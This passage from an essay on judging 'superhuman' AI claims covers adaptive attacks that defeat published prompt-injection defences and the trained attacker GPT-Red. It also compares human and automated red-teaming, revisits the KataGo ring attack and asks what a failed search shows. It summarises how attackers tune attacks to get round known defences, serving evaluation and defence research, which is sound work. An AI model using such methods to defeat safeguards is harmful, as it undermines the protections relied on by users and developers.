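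The same problem has returned with language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with ready-made attacks do not account for a well-resourced attacker, who will tune an attack to get round a known defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

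### People and programs as attackers

The ring attack needed both a program to find it and a person, Pelrine, to adapt it. It is harder to say whether programs or people are better attackers overall, partly because red-teaming has no standard measure of success (*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 puzzles, most of which involved tricking a language model. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the puzzles. People who used some automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for people working entirely by hand.

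This gap probably overstates the benefit of automation, because people chose their own methods and those who write scripts may well be more skilled or persistent. The researchers also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which would tend to put persistent people in that group. More than half of the automated cases combined scripts with manual work, and these succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated cases. On some puzzles that required creativity, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

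Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on a selected group of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the humans succeeded every time. But the human figure combines the results of more than 500 competition participants, so an individual expert might not have beaten the program.

By July 2026 the programs were much stronger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. GPT-Red practised against many defending models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, but with several defenders it learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

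To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues and replaced the human attacks with new ones. The target was an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could test attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the humans.

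OpenAI's superhuman claim concerns average-case performance on a fixed set of scenarios. GPT-5.5 went from matching people to beating them once it could query the target, so access clearly made a large difference. A fair contest would give people and programs the same information and the same number of attempts. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, which may have included the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

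*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that an AI agent called ARTEMIS missed some flaws that human professionals had found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of these flaws, it found each at least once. The agent could carry out the attacks but had trouble recognising where to look.

Programs now seem better than people at attacking a given target in a given scenario. The evidence that they are better at deciding what to attack is much weaker. A tester should therefore use both people and programs. People can study a program's successful attacks, work out the weakness and suggest where else it might occur. The program can then try many variations.

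OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and then to test it. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time on the competition scenarios, and none of the old human attacks really worked. The old attacks are only a sanity check, because nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red is a harder test, since it can revise an attack after seeing how the model responds, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo's repaired networks also did well until researchers trained the attacker further against them, so the next step would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

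### What a claim should report

Anyone who makes a superhuman claim should report the task and its rules, the human baseline, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the computation they used, the time allowed, whether the system could learn, and the date and version tested. The rules should include how the tester decides what counts as a failure. If nobody has attacked the system, the person making the claim should say so.

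This is how the list applies to KataGo at the time of the ring attack:

| What to report | KataGo |
|---|---|
| Task and rules | Go on a 19-by-19 board with no handicap, under Tromp-Taylor rules |
| Human baseline | Indirect: ELF OpenGo, a weaker program, won 20 of 20 games against four leading professionals |
| Attacker's access | Could query the network but not see its weights; legal moves only |
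| Attempts and compute | 1,000 test games, after training that took 2,223 days of V100 time, about 14% of KataGo's own |
| Time allowed | 4,096 visits per move for KataGo, 600 for the attacker |
| Could the system learn? | No |
| Date and version | Network from June 2022, before training on rings |
| Result | The attacker won 97.3% of the games |

Before the attack, the entries on the attacker would have been blank, so a reader could have seen at once that the evidence was about ordinary play and that nobody had reported a serious search for the worst case.

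The human baseline was also indirect, because ELF OpenGo, not KataGo, had won the twenty straight games against professionals. Those wins are consistent with a true loss rate of up to 14%. Applying them to KataGo requires assuming that a program that beats ELF OpenGo will do at least as well against professionals. That assumption was reasonable for ordinary play, and Shin Jin-seo's match has since supported it, but it depends on skill being transitive.

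The completed list replaces the word "superhuman" with a claim about ordinary play and a separate figure for the worst case. With the 1,000 games, the worst-case figure is accurate to about one percentage point.

Someone making the claim about a current network in December 2026 would have to enter "not tested" for the worst case.

### When a search finds nothing

Because a failed attack cannot prove that a system has no weakness, Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best evidence an evaluation can provide for a defence is that evaluators tried as hard as they could to break it and failed.

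The calculation behind the 3/*n* rule also applies to failed searches. If a tester trains five attackers independently and none succeeds, the exact upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is still 45%. Few testers could afford the 300 training runs needed to lower the bound to 1%, and even then it would cover only attackers trained in the same way for the same length of time. The original Go attacker stalled for a long time before it learned to beat deep search, so a tester who ran out of budget during that stall would have reported that the attack failed.

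A failed search for weaknesses is more informative if the tester also runs the same attack on a system with a known weakness. For Go, the obvious choice is KataGo's 2022 network. If a new method of attack cannot find the ring weakness in that network, its failure against a current network is little evidence that the current network is sound.

If the attack fails, the tester should report the effort spent as a lower bound on what a successful attack would take, for example that an attacker with query access and 3,000 days of V100 time won less than 5% of its games. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues note that many real computer systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can supply. They would not consider a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day.

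A formal bound would cover opponents that no search has tried, but to establish one, researchers have to go through the whole game, as in limit hold'em, or find a proof that skips most of it, as in checkers. Neither is feasible for Go or no-limit hold'em. A tester could calculate exact results for a smaller version of Go, but they might not carry over to the full game. A program could play perfectly on a 5-by-5 board, which has no room for a large ring of stones, and still misjudge rings on a full-sized board.

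Language models present a further difficulty because nobody has defined a harmful answer exactly enough for a proof. Developers may still be able to prove something narrower about the software around a model, such as that an agent cannot send an email until a person approves it. That guarantee would hold whatever text an attacker wrote, although the attacker could still try to deceive the person approving the email.
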